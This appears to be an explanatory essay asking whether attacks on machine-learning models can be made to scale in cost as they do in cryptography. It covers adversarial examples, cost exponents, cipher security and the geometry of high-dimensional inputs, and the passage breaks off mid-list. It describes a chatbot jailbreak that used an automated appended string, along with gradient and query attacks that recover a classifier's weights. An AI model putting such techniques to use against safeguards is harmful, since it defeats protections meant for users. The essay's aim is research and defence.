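# Can attacks on machine learning be made to cost far more than defence, as in cryptography?

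## What it means for attack cost to outgrow effort

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The resulting program, called a model, may sort photographs, filter malware or answer questions in ordinary language. Some people benefit from a model's mistakes and try to cause them. For more than a decade researchers have proposed defences, and other researchers have broken most of them. Cryptography, which keeps messages secret and authentic, has a far better record, because a user who does very little computation can force an eavesdropper to do more than anyone could carry out. Whether machine learning can get a similar advantage depends on how the work needed for an attack changes as attacker and defender commit more resources.

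An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered or composed so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Goodfellow (2018) traces the term to Christian Szegedy's work on image classifiers. Szegedy started from an ordinary picture and used the model's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the score of a chosen wrong label. Changes too small to see were enough to make the model give the wrong label. In one well-known pair, both pictures look to a person like the same school bus, but the model labels the second an ostrich. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defences, suggested one reason in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. A model that learns to separate dogs from cats may rely on the fine texture of the fur, which works well on normal photographs, but an attacker can alter the texture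 without changing the animal's shape.

Carlini's language-model case was an attack on a commercial chatbot (Gemini, as Carlini recalled). An automated search found a string to append to a request for abusive content. Such strings mostly look like noise, but one fragment of this one was close to a plain English instruction to write the opposite afterwards. The chatbot wrote the abuse and then complimented the user. A *jailbreak* is an input like this, which gets a language model to give help that its training or safeguards were meant to block.

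Much of the early literature used a narrower definition, which required the altered input to lie within a set distance of a natural one. In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018), the computer scientist David Evans objected that this puts a very unnatural limit on the attacker. Someone sending malware past a filter needs the file to keep doing its damage and the filter to classify it as harmless, but has no reason to care how much the file has changed. Evans's group searched for such files by randomly mutating 500 malicious PDFs, and found one simple change that worked on 162 of them.

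### What each side spends

The *defender* is whoever trains or runs the model, and the *attacker* is anyone who wants a wrong or forbidden output from it. How much the attacker knows strongly affects how much work an attack takes. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has full access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients directly. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and has to estimate the gradients from many queries. In Evans's 2018 figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a white-box method took 82 optimisation steps on average to push an image into the class the model had rated least likely. A black-box method took 60,378 queries.

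*Attack cost* means the resources (compute, queries, money or expert hours) that an attack needs to succeed with a stated probability. It depends heavily on what counts as success. Evans (2019), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, considered an attacker who wants to fool a model on any ten images out of 1,000. The model had already gone through *adversarial training*, which teaches a model to handle attacked inputs by training on them. An attacker who took the images in random order needed about 24,000 queries, while one who first used their own models to guess which images would be easy needed about 20. Goodfellow points out that a real attacker can also search for one input that causes a mistake and then send it every time, which lowers the attack cost further.

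*Defence cost* is what the defender spends on training and on each query, plus the accuracy lost and the legitimate requests refused because of the defence. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe current mitigations as expensive and harmful to accuracy. For example, one of Evans's defences smooths each image before it reaches the model. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, smoothing raised accuracy on adversarial images from 2.78% to 68.11% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 69.70% to 65.40%. Honest users bear that loss of 4.3 points even if nobody attacks. The gain is less certain, because the attacks tested took no account of the smoothing. A cipher has no equivalent loss. Carlini made the same point in The Cognitive Revolution interview, saying that a cipher only has to resist attack, whereas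 a model has to be useful first.

### Two questions in one phrase

It is tempting to say that defenders want attack cost to grow faster than attacker effort. But effort is a cost. If it means what the attacker spends, then attack cost and effort are the same quantity and neither can outgrow the other. There are two sensible questions that the phrase might stand for:

- Does the cost of a successful attack grow faster than the defender's spending?
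- Does the attacker's success grow more slowly than the attacker's own spending?

Whether attackers face diminishing returns is a separate question from whether defenders can easily make attacks harder. Someone guessing a cipher's key has a chance of success proportional to the number of guesses, so the returns to attacking don't diminish. The cipher is still safe because its designer can increase the number of possible keys with very little effort. Now imagine a chatbot on which every doubling of an attacker's attempts adds only five percentage points to the success rate. Returns to attacking diminish steeply, but if the defender can't lower the success rate for a given number of attempts, further work on defence is wasted.

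Experiments that fix the budget on both sides answer neither question. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) criticises the earlier literature on these grounds, because many attacks succeed more often with more compute, so results from one budget and a few model sizes support only limited conclusions about the balance between attack and defence.

### The cost exponent

For the defender's side of the matter, a single number is often enough. Let $D$ be defence cost and $A$ attack cost, and suppose that over some range

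$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The power $s$ is the *cost exponent*. When the defender doubles spending, attack cost rises by a factor of $2^s$, which is 1.4 at $s = 0.5$, 2 at $s = 1$ and 4 at $s = 2$. The differences widen quickly at larger multiples:

| Defence spending multiplied by | Attack cost at s = 0.5 | Attack cost at s = 1 | Attack cost at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 4 |
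| 10 | × 3.2 | × 10 | × 100 |
| 100 | × 10 | × 100 | × 10,000 |

At $s = 1$, the ratio of attack cost to defence cost stays constant. As both sides spend more, the ratio rises if $s$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. At $s = 0.5$, for example, the defender must spend a hundred times as much to make attacks ten times more expensive. Two measurements of attack cost $A$ and defence cost $D$ are enough for a rough estimate, since $s = \log(A_2/A_1)/\log(D_2/D_1)$. If a developer quadruples training compute and the attack then needs twice as much compute as before, $s$ is 0.5.

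A cipher does not fit the formula for any fixed $s$. One extra key bit doubles the cost of guessing the key, while the honest user's cost barely rises. If the user's cost is proportional to the key length $n$ and the attacker's to $2^n$, the exponent at any given length is $n \ln 2$, which is about 89 for a 128-bit key and rises with key length. So even $s = 2$, which would be a very good result in machine learning, would differ in kind from the exponential gap that cryptographers have.

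The exponent $s$ does not show how much an attack costs to begin with. If an attack costs $100 against a defence that cost $1 million, then at $s = 2$ a tenfold increase in defence spending raises the cost of the attack to only $10,000, which many people can still afford. Papers also report exponents other than $s$. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), for instance, the defence compute needed to hold a fixed attack to 10% success grows as the 0.60 power of model size. That exponent is not $s$, because the attacker's budget does not vary.

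### Units and constant factors

Researchers measure attack cost in several units. FLOPs (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) suit white-box attacks, where the attacker supplies the hardware. The number of queries suits black-box attacks on a service that can limit queries or charge for them. Money allows comparison between the two. Expert hours matter when someone has to invent the attack, but much less once the attack is published.

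The choice of unit can change the answer. Suppose a model is ten times larger than its predecessor and needs ten times the compute for each query, but is no harder to fool, so an attack still takes 1,000 queries. Attack cost is unchanged when measured in queries, giving an exponent of 0, but rises tenfold when measured in FLOPs, giving an exponent of 1. The compute the defender needs to serve every honest user also rises tenfold.

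*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) contains evidence that this is a practical problem. It measures attacks by the total FLOPs they use instead of the usual fixed number of queries, and some models that look robust by query count do badly on this measure. Larger models strongly deterred gradient attacks, which use a lot of compute, but gave minimal protection against ready-made templates, which use little. Attackers could also reduce the compute needed to attack a larger model by preparing the attack on a smaller stand-in and carrying it over. Since an attacker can choose whichever working method uses the least compute, making gradient attacks more compute-intensive does little for a defender whose model is still vulnerable to templates.

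A defence changes the scaling only if it changes what the defender gains from each further unit of effort. Multiplying the attacker's work once by a constant factor does not. Cryptographers often discount even large constant factors. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports a speed-up of roughly 200 to 800 times against a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher, reducing the estimated work from $2^{99}$ operations to about $2^{90}$. The improvement has no practical effect, because the attacker would still need the encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen blocks of text. Where each key bit doubles the work, ten more bits would also more than cancel an 800-fold gain.

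A machine-learning defence that made attacks cost 800 times more would be valuable, but if its designer could not raise the cost again, the lead would last only until attackers found a larger budget or a better method. Attack methods do improve. Evans and colleagues combined two known black-box attacks and cut the queries needed per adversarial example on CIFAR-10 from 1,227 to 227, while raising the success rate from 92.2% to 98.1%.

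### Why people compare the two fields

The comparison with cryptography draws heavily on a table that Evans showed near the end of the 2018 keynote. It compared three fields by the attack success probability typical of the state of the art, how researchers describe attackers, and the role of proofs. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini reused the probabilities, crediting Evans, and added the level at which researchers in each field would call a system broken.

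| Field | Attack success probability (Carlini) | Broken at (Carlini) | Models of the attacker (Evans) | Proofs (Evans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ | Information-theoretic or resource-bounded | Required |
| Systems security | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ | Capabilities, motivations, rationality | Common |
| Adversarial machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ | White-box, black-box | "Making progress?" |

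On this account, machine learning researchers considered a defence respectable if attacks succeeded half the time (a probability of $2^{-1}$), and called it broken once they always succeeded ($2^0$). Cryptographers worry even when an attacker's odds only double, because they reason that attacks only get better.

These are round numbers for a lecture, and they don't all measure the same thing. The cryptographic figure is most naturally read as the chance that a single guess at a 128-bit key is right, whereas the machine-learning figure is closer to the share of targets on which a full search succeeds. Still, machine learning's low ranking in the table was fair at the time. Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences from one 2018 conference and broke seven. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini later reported that attacks had reduced 13 more defences, from 2018 to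 2020, to roughly zero accuracy. Carlini made exceptions for adversarial training and for certified defences, which come with a proof that no change to an input below a certain size will alter the model's answer.

Carlini then asked whether the field was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, and answered "Maybe not." The reasons were the table and a set of altered images with the same measured distortion, a reminder that the field usually measures distortion as a simple distance between pixels. Carlini concluded, "We are crypto pre-Shannon." Claude Shannon gave cryptography its first formal notions in the 1940s, so Carlini was comparing machine learning to cryptography before anyone could say precisely what a secure system was. Evans quoted the remark in 2019 as a description of the field at that time.

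Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, was more hopeful in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Schneier wrote that attacks came easily and defences broke soon after publication, but that the same had been true of cryptography in the 1990s, and that science eventually settled down. Schneier also warned that the analogy "only goes so far", because machine learning has nothing like the same mathematical footing. This difference weakens the analogy considerably, since cryptographers in the 1990s already had formal definitions to test their designs against. Carlini's remark is about the lack of such definitions in machine learning.

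Evans's table is also limited because it records levels but not how they change with spending. A short note on the blog naml.us, *Exponentially harder isn't hard enough yet*, shows why that matters. In a well-designed cryptographic system, the attacker must do exponentially more work than the defender, given suitable hardness assumptions (unproved but well-tested beliefs that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem). The note suggests that the same may be true in many other settings, such as choosing good representatives or not overpaying for advertised goods, and that people may not yet be intelligent enough as defenders to make the attacker's exponential burden prohibitive. Better access to information might help in the meantime.

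The note calls this "a hopeful thought" and models neither example, so it is not evidence that machine learning has such an advantage. But the logical point is sound. If attack cost follows $2^n$, it is 32 units for a defender who can manage only $n = 5$ and about $10^{15}$ for one who can manage $n = 50$. Someone who measured attack cost only at $n = 5$ would see a weak defence and couldn't tell how fast the cost grows with $n$.

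## How cryptography makes breaking a cipher far costlier than using it

A cipher scrambles messages under a *key*, a string of random bits that the sender and receiver share and keep from everyone else. The design of a good cipher is public, so the key is all that an eavesdropper lacks. The crudest way to find it is *key search*:

1. The attacker intercepts a scrambled block whose contents they already know, such as the standard opening of a file.
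2. They pick a candidate key, encrypt the known contents with it, and compare the result with the intercepted block.
3. If the two differ, they cross off that key and try another.
4. If the two match, they try the key on a second known block to rule out a coincidence.

A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, and on average an attacker finds the right one after trying half of them. For a 128-bit key, that is $2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ guesses. A machine making $10^{18}$ guesses a second would need roughly $5 \times 10^{12}$ years, nearly 400 times the age of the universe. The same machine would find a 56-bit key, the length used in the 1977 American encryption standard, in about 0.04 seconds.

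A longer key adds little work for the user. AES puts each block through ten rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires about 40% more computation, but it multiplies the number of possible keys by $2^{128}$. The cost exponent between these two key lengths is about 264. Cryptographers use the term *security parameter* for a number, such as the key length, that they can raise to make a scheme harder to break.

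Counting guesses leaves out the work in each guess. Bernstein and Chou, in *CryptAttackTester*, built software that specifies an attack down to single bit operations, predicts how many it needs and its chance of success, and checks the predictions by simulating the attack on small cases. They estimated that key search against AES-128 takes a median of under $2^{141.89}$ bit operations, or about 30,000 per guess. NIST, the US standards agency, had estimated $2^{143}$ and used that figure as the minimum security level for a new generation of standards. NIST's figure was a little more than double theirs, an error equivalent to about one bit of key length.

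### What a security claim contains

Key search is only one attack. Cryptographers want a security claim to cover every attack within some limit on the attacker's resources, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Shannon showed in 1949 that a cipher can resist an attacker with unlimited computing power, but only if the key is at least as long as the message. Encrypting a film would take a key as large as the film. Yevgeniy Dodis, a computer scientist at New York University, explains in Nautilus' *The Cost of Cryptography* (2013) that cryptographers got short, reusable keys by assuming that the attacker has limited computing power and by accepting a tiny chance that the attack succeeds anyway. Reusing a key makes Shannon's kind of cipher breakable. When someone on the Soviet side reused keys meant for a single message, Western codebreakers read about 3,000 secret messages.

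A modern claim makes both concessions precise. As Evans sets it out, a threat model in cryptography specifies the attacker's goals, information, actions and resources. Cryptographers usually write these down as a game between an attacker and a *challenger*, who stands in for the honest user. A standard game for secrecy goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a random key.
2. The attacker chooses messages, and the challenger returns their encryptions.
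3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The challenger tosses a coin, encrypts one of them, and returns the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, then guesses which of the two messages the challenger encrypted.

A blind guess is correct half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's *advantage*, $|\Pr[\text{correct}] - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The security claim is that no attacker who uses less than $t$ computation and requests fewer than $q$ encryptions has an advantage above a tiny $\varepsilon$. In a more theoretical version, the attacker's resources may grow as any fixed power of the security parameter, and the advantage must shrink faster than the inverse of every such power.

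This definition is demanding. If a cipher always turns the same message into the same output, the attacker can ask for the encryption of one of the two messages at step 4, compare it with the output they were given, and win every time without learning anything about the key. To pass, a cipher has to mix fresh randomness into each encryption. The definition builds on semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali worked out in the 1980s. It requires that an eavesdropper who holds the scrambled message have no advantage over one who doesn't.

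Proving that no efficient attacker can succeed would also prove the open conjecture that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Cryptographers therefore assume that a particular problem is hard and give a *reduction*, a method for turning any successful attack into a solution to that problem.

In 1979 Michael Rabin published a cipher with a proof that any program able to break it could also be used to factor a large number $N$. $N$ is the product of two large secret primes, and the proof assumes that nobody can factor it efficiently. The cipher encrypts a number $x$ as the remainder of $x^2$ on division by $N$, so reading a message means finding a square root modulo $N$. Suppose an attacker has a program that finds such roots. The attacker chooses a random $x$, squares it modulo $N$, and gives the program the remainder.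 The remainder normally has four square roots, $x$ and $-x$ and another pair, and it doesn't show which one the attacker chose. Half the time, the program therefore returns a root $r$ from the other pair, and the greatest common divisor of $r - x$ and $N$ is one of the secret primes. For example, if $N = 77$ and $x = 10$, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. If the program returns 45, which also squares to 23 modulo 77, the difference is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7.

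So anyone who can read random messages in Rabin's cipher can also factor $N$. Plain squaring still loses the game above because it always encrypts a message the same way, so practical versions add randomness. If someone found a fast way to factor, the reduction would still be correct, but the cipher would be insecure.

AES has no such reduction. Cryptographers directly assume that its output looks random to anyone without the key, and they use reductions to show that larger systems containing AES are about as safe as AES itself.

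### Hardness on average, and near misses

A problem is hard in the *worst case* if no efficient algorithm solves every instance of it. A cipher's user draws a key at random and needs that key to be hard to find, so cryptography requires a stronger property, *average-case* hardness. A problem has this property if every efficient algorithm fails on all but a negligible share of randomly drawn instances.

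A problem can be hard in the worst case even though many of its instances are easy. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a number picked at random is often trivial. Factoring is useful to cryptographers only because they know how to generate hard instances, by multiplying two large random primes. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. In the worst case, this problem is among the hardest of its class. But their scheme produced only instances with a hidden structure, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found an efficient way to solve those. Some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, offer a better guarantee. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that anyone who could solve random instances of one such problem could also solve the hardest instances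 of a related one.

Average-case hardness also depends on the attacker learning nothing from wrong guesses. If a lock displayed how many bits of a guess were right, an attacker could flip one bit at a time, keep each flip that raised the count, and open a 128-bit lock in about 130 tries. Cipher designers work hard to remove such feedback. In AES, a key with one wrong bit produces output that differs from the correct output in about half its bits, just as an unrelated key would.

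Sloppy engineering can restore the feedback. In 1996 Paul Kocher noticed that the running time of RSA, a widely used system related to factoring, depended on how many 1s the secret key contained. By timing many runs with the same key, Kocher could recover the whole key. According to Nautilus, attackers rarely break the encryption algorithm itself and usually find a way around it. The work needed for key search is therefore an upper limit on the work an attacker has to do.

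### Smaller gaps

Some cryptographic schemes give the defender a much smaller advantage. Merkle devised one in 1974 that lets two people agree on a secret over a public line. Alice prepares $N$ puzzles, each of which takes about $N$ steps to solve and contains a random label and a random key, and sends them all to Bob. Bob picks one, solves it, and announces the label, and Alice looks up the matching key. Each of them has done about $N$ steps. An eavesdropper who hears the label doesn't know which puzzle it came from and has to solve about half of them, which takes on the order of $N^2$ steps.

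That is a cost exponent of 2, the most favourable column in the table of the previous section, but it still gives Alice and Bob little protection. If they do a billion steps each, the eavesdropper needs around $10^{18}$, which would take the machine imagined above about a second. To make the eavesdropper do $2^{127}$ steps, Alice and Bob would each need to do about $10^{19}$, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second more than 400 years.

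Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that Merkle's exponent of 2 is the best possible in the *random-oracle model*. In this idealised setting, everyone can query the same perfectly random function, and only queries count as work. If the honest parties make $n$ queries to agree on a key, an attacker can always find it with on the order of $n^2$ queries. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich had shown twenty years earlier that roughly $n^6$ queries were enough. Strangers who want a bigger gap have to use a problem such as factoring, which has more structure than a random function, and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure.

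In *proof of work*, which Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 to deter junk email, the gap between the attacker's work and the defender's disappears, because an honest sender has to solve the same puzzle as a spammer. Before sending a message, each must find a number that, when combined with the message and put through a scrambling function, gives an output starting with $k$ zeros. This takes about $2^k$ tries, and the recipient can check the result with one. Doubling the difficulty doubles the work per message for both senders, so the attacker's work grows in proportion to the defender's, which is an exponent of 1. Proof of work can still deter someone who needs to send a million messages and earns almost nothing from each, as can a charge for queries to a model.

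### What the security rests on

A scheme's *work factor* is the effort that the best known attack requires, and cryptographers choose key lengths that make that effort infeasible. For AES, the best practical attack takes nearly as much effort as trying every key, so a 128-bit key gives about 128 bits of security. RSA needs a key of about 3,072 bits for the same level, because factoring methods are much faster than trying every key. If someone finds a better attack, keys have to get longer.

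In 2026 AI systems began finding such attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a candidate for a NIST standard for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's model, with occasional human guidance, found the attack in about 60 hours for around $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key at HAWK's smallest size from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. That work still grows exponentially with key length, so doubling the key would restore the original security, but HAWK would lose much of its appeal because its keys would no longer be small. Longer keys could not save SIKE, an earlier candidate for the post-quantum standards (which should hold even against quantum computers), which attackers broke completely in an hour on a laptop.

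A quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on November 30 shows why it matters which parameter a designer raises. It attacks *structured* lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient. The most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored this structure (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), but the new algorithm exploits it. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, gives its running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Leaving out the constants, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises $n^{\log_2 n}$ only from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$, whereas an exponential running time of $2^n$ would rise from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$.

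However, the constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest versions of NIST's current lattice standards this way would take well over $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, far more than older attacks need. Those standards also keep $n$ at 256 and reach higher security by adding components. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and can't yet say whether they will threaten the standards. It recommends that users choose the highest security level their application can support.

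An even wider gap between growth rates and practical running times appeared in October, when OpenAI published a computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time in the worst case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That includes any input that fits in a computer's memory, so a hardness assumption can be false without making any real key easier to find.

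The most serious findings are also the ones with the fewest public details. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated jointly that tests of unreleased models at each company had led researchers to flaws in some of the encryption and signature methods used online. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and three US government bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, had reached a similar assessment three days earlier. The findings are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

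The joint statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. After receiving a briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Without details, outsiders can't work out how far the work factor has fallen, or whether longer keys would help. After assessing the results that Anthropic reported, NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards but thinks cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections.

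Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the evidence so far doesn't show the foundations failing. Anthropic's published research produced no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and it left unstructured lattices as secure as before. Goldwasser wants designers to choose parameters large enough to withstand the attacks that AI will find. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the lattice claims match CIRG's. The advice assumes that the computation an attack needs will keep rising steeply as the parameter increases, which held for HAWK but not for SIKE.

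Confidence in a cipher comes mostly from how long people have tried and failed to break it. The McEliece cryptosystem dates from 1978, and Bernstein and Chou report that later improvements to the best line of attack have not changed the rate at which the attack's cost grows. They also list several published attack analyses that turned out to be wrong, sometimes years later. In one, correcting a sign error moved the point at which a quantum attack would become useful from a lattice parameter of about 6,000 down to 2,000. Even in cryptography, attack costs are estimates that people revise, but the quantity being estimated is well defined, and researchers can check the formulas on small keys before trusting them for large ones.

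### Features to look for in machine learning

Five features account for most of the cipher's advantage, and each gives a test to apply to a machine-learning defence.

- The defender has a secret that the attacker lacks and can't work out from what the system reveals. Proof of work has no such secret, which is why spammers and honest senders pay the same price.
- There is an exact success condition. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, points out that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. Whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, or a chatbot's answer is really harmful, may take a person to judge.
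- Near misses earn no partial credit. A defence fails this test if an attacker can tell from the model's scores, gradients or partly helpful answers that one failed attempt came closer than another.
- Instances are hard on average. If an attacker can choose among a thousand targets and a handful are easy, the difficulty of the rest offers little protection.
- The defender can cheaply raise a parameter that makes attacks much more expensive. Merkle's puzzles have the other four features, yet their users would need centuries of computing to get the protection that AES gives almost for free.

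## Why a large input space is not like a large key space

Many image classifiers take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel needs one number each for red, green and blue, so a picture consists of 150,528 numbers. Each number has 256 possible levels, which makes about $2^{1{,}204{,}000}$ possible pictures. Even an attacker who may change each number by at most one level, up or down, can turn a single photograph into roughly $2^{238{,}600}$ versions. Nobody can search the $2^{128}$ values of an AES key, so one might naturally hope that nobody can search these pictures either.

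Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) give a careful version of this argument in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They point out that there are exponentially many ways to tamper with a high-dimensional input, and that experience in cryptography suggests attackers with limited computing power might be far less able to find ones that work than attackers with unlimited power. Goodfellow and Papernot draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* They argue that a huge number of possible inputs makes defence harder, because a model has to produce good outputs for all of them.

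Neither observation is enough to determine how much work an attack takes. That depends on how much the attacker learns from a failed attempt about where to look next. A very simple classifier is enough to show the difference.

### A linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

The classifier labels the picture "cat" if the score $f(x)$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let $d$ be 150,528, and let every weight be either $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. The attacker has a picture of a dog, wants the label "cat", and may change each number in the picture by at most $\varepsilon$.

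An attacker who has the weights raises every number with a positive weight and lowers the rest. Each change adds $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ to the score, so together they add $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, or about $388\varepsilon$, in a single step. If the numbers in a picture vary independently with a standard deviation of 60 levels, the scores also have a standard deviation of 60. Changing every number by one level in this way, which nobody would notice, moves the score by about 388.

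Now take an attacker who tosses a coin for each number to decide whether to raise or lower it. Most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about $\varepsilon$. To get even half of the maximum shift, three-quarters of the coin tosses must agree with the weights. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits the chance of that:

$$\Pr\left[\text{shift} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\right] \le e^{-d/8} \approx 2^{-27{,}000}$$

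Blind search is therefore far more hopeless here than against AES.

Most attackers are somewhere in between. Suppose they can't see the weights but can submit pictures and read the score. They submit the original, then raise one of its $d$ numbers at a time and note whether the score goes up or down. After $d + 1$ queries, they have the sign of every weight. The same method opens the 128-bit lock from the previous section that displays how many bits are right.

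| What the attacker uses | Work needed for half the maximum shift or more | Work if $d$ doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns, no feedback | at least $2^{27{,}000}$ tries | at least $2^{54{,}000}$ tries |
| Scores from queries | 150,529 queries | 301,057 queries |
| The weights | one step | one step |

Suppose a defender uses $d$ as a security parameter and moves to larger pictures to make attacks harder. Doubling $d$ doubles the defender's computation per picture and quadruples the total for the query attack, which needs twice as many queries, each taking twice the computation. The attacker's computation therefore grows as the square of the defender's, as it does for Merkle's puzzles. But the signs don't depend on the picture, so the attacker needs to find them only once and can then alter any number of pictures. For an attacker who has the weights, computation grows only in proportion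 to the defender's. Doubling $d$ also helps both attackers, because the maximum shift $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ grows by 41%, so smaller changes to each number are enough.

### What the attacker can exploit

The score from each query shows the attacker whether one small change to the input helped, and these improvements add up. Trying a wrong AES key gives no comparable feedback, even if only one bit is wrong.

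An attack also has a great many acceptable solutions. Of the $2^{150{,}528}$ ways to choose which numbers to raise and which to lower, about $2^{122{,}000}$ produce at least half the maximum shift. These are still a minute fraction of the total, so an attacker guessing blindly would almost never find one. But an attacker with some information doesn't need to get every sign right. Learning only half of the signs, and leaving the other numbers alone, gives half of the maximum shift, whereas having half the bits of a key doesn't let someone read half of the message.

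Finally, the attacker starts with a picture and needs to find an input close to it, while key search has no such starting point. A smooth function is nearly a straight line over a short distance, so a slope measured at the starting picture is still roughly right at the end of the attack.

### Deep networks over short distances

Modern networks are not linear, so the calculation above might not carry over. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested early on that it does, and that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for networks with random weights. Each of the network's $k$ neurons takes a randomly weighted sum of the $d$ input numbers and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. The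 network then adds up the results with random signs.

They scaled the network so that a typical input has length $\sqrt{d}$ and its score is about 1 in size. The slope of the score is then also roughly 1, and it hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. So a step of roughly constant length along the gradient can reverse the sign of the score. That step is around $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, or about a quarter of one percent for $d = 150{,}528$, ignoring a constant factor. The function may be very complicated far from the starting point, but the attack doesn't depend on its behaviour there.

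The proof covers networks with up to nearly exponentially many neurons in $d$, under some conditions that depend on the non-linear function. For one common choice of function, Bubeck and colleagues note that a single direction works for all inputs, as in the linear case. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a wider range of non-linear functions.

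People don't use networks with random weights, and training can make a one-step attack fail. Bubeck and colleagues recount that adversarial training on one-step attacks made networks somewhat resistant to them, but attacks that took several steps still worked. Training on multi-step attacks then gave better resistance. The attacker therefore needs more steps, but not exponentially more. Even the black-box attack in Evans's CIFAR-10 figures needed only about 20 queries for each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture, which is much closer to what the query attack on the linear classifier needs than to what blind search needs.

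### Why mistakes can be close to almost every input

For some kinds of data, adversarial examples provably exist whatever the model's internal design. Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 fair coin tosses and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. To keep the mistakes as far as possible from the other strings, a designer would put them all at one extreme, for example on the strings with at least 5,116 heads. A typical string has about 5,000 heads, so changing about 116 tails to heads turns it into one the classifier gets wrong. For 99% of strings, 232 changes (2.3% of the tosses) are enough. A theorem by Lawrence Harper shows that no other arrangement of the mistakes would require more changes.

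This is an instance of *concentration of measure*. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that isn't too improbable lies close to almost every point. For $n$ coin tosses, the number that must change to reach such a set grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so making the string four times as long halves the share of tosses that must change. A larger input space again makes the attacker's task easier.

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) credit Justin Gilmer and colleagues with starting this line of work. It covers several kinds of input, including points spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube or sphere and points whose coordinates follow independent bell curves. The results apply only to classifiers that already make some mistakes. They also establish only that nearby mistakes exist, not that an attacker can find them, just as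 knowing that a cipher's key exists doesn't help an eavesdropper find it.

### When an attacker can also find them

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked whether a classifier could be safe because its nearby mistakes are too hard to find. For one broad family of data, they proved that it can't. The data must follow a *product distribution*, meaning that the parts of the input are independent of one another. The measure of closeness is *Hamming distance*, the number of parts that differ, however large each difference is. The attacker can check whether the classifier is wrong on any chosen input and can draw fresh random inputs, but sees no scores, gradients or weights. Leaving out some technical details, the attack goes through the input one part at a time:

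1. The attacker fixes the parts already dealt with, fills in the rest at random many times, and counts how often the classifier makes a mistake. This gives an estimate of the chance of ending up at a mistake.
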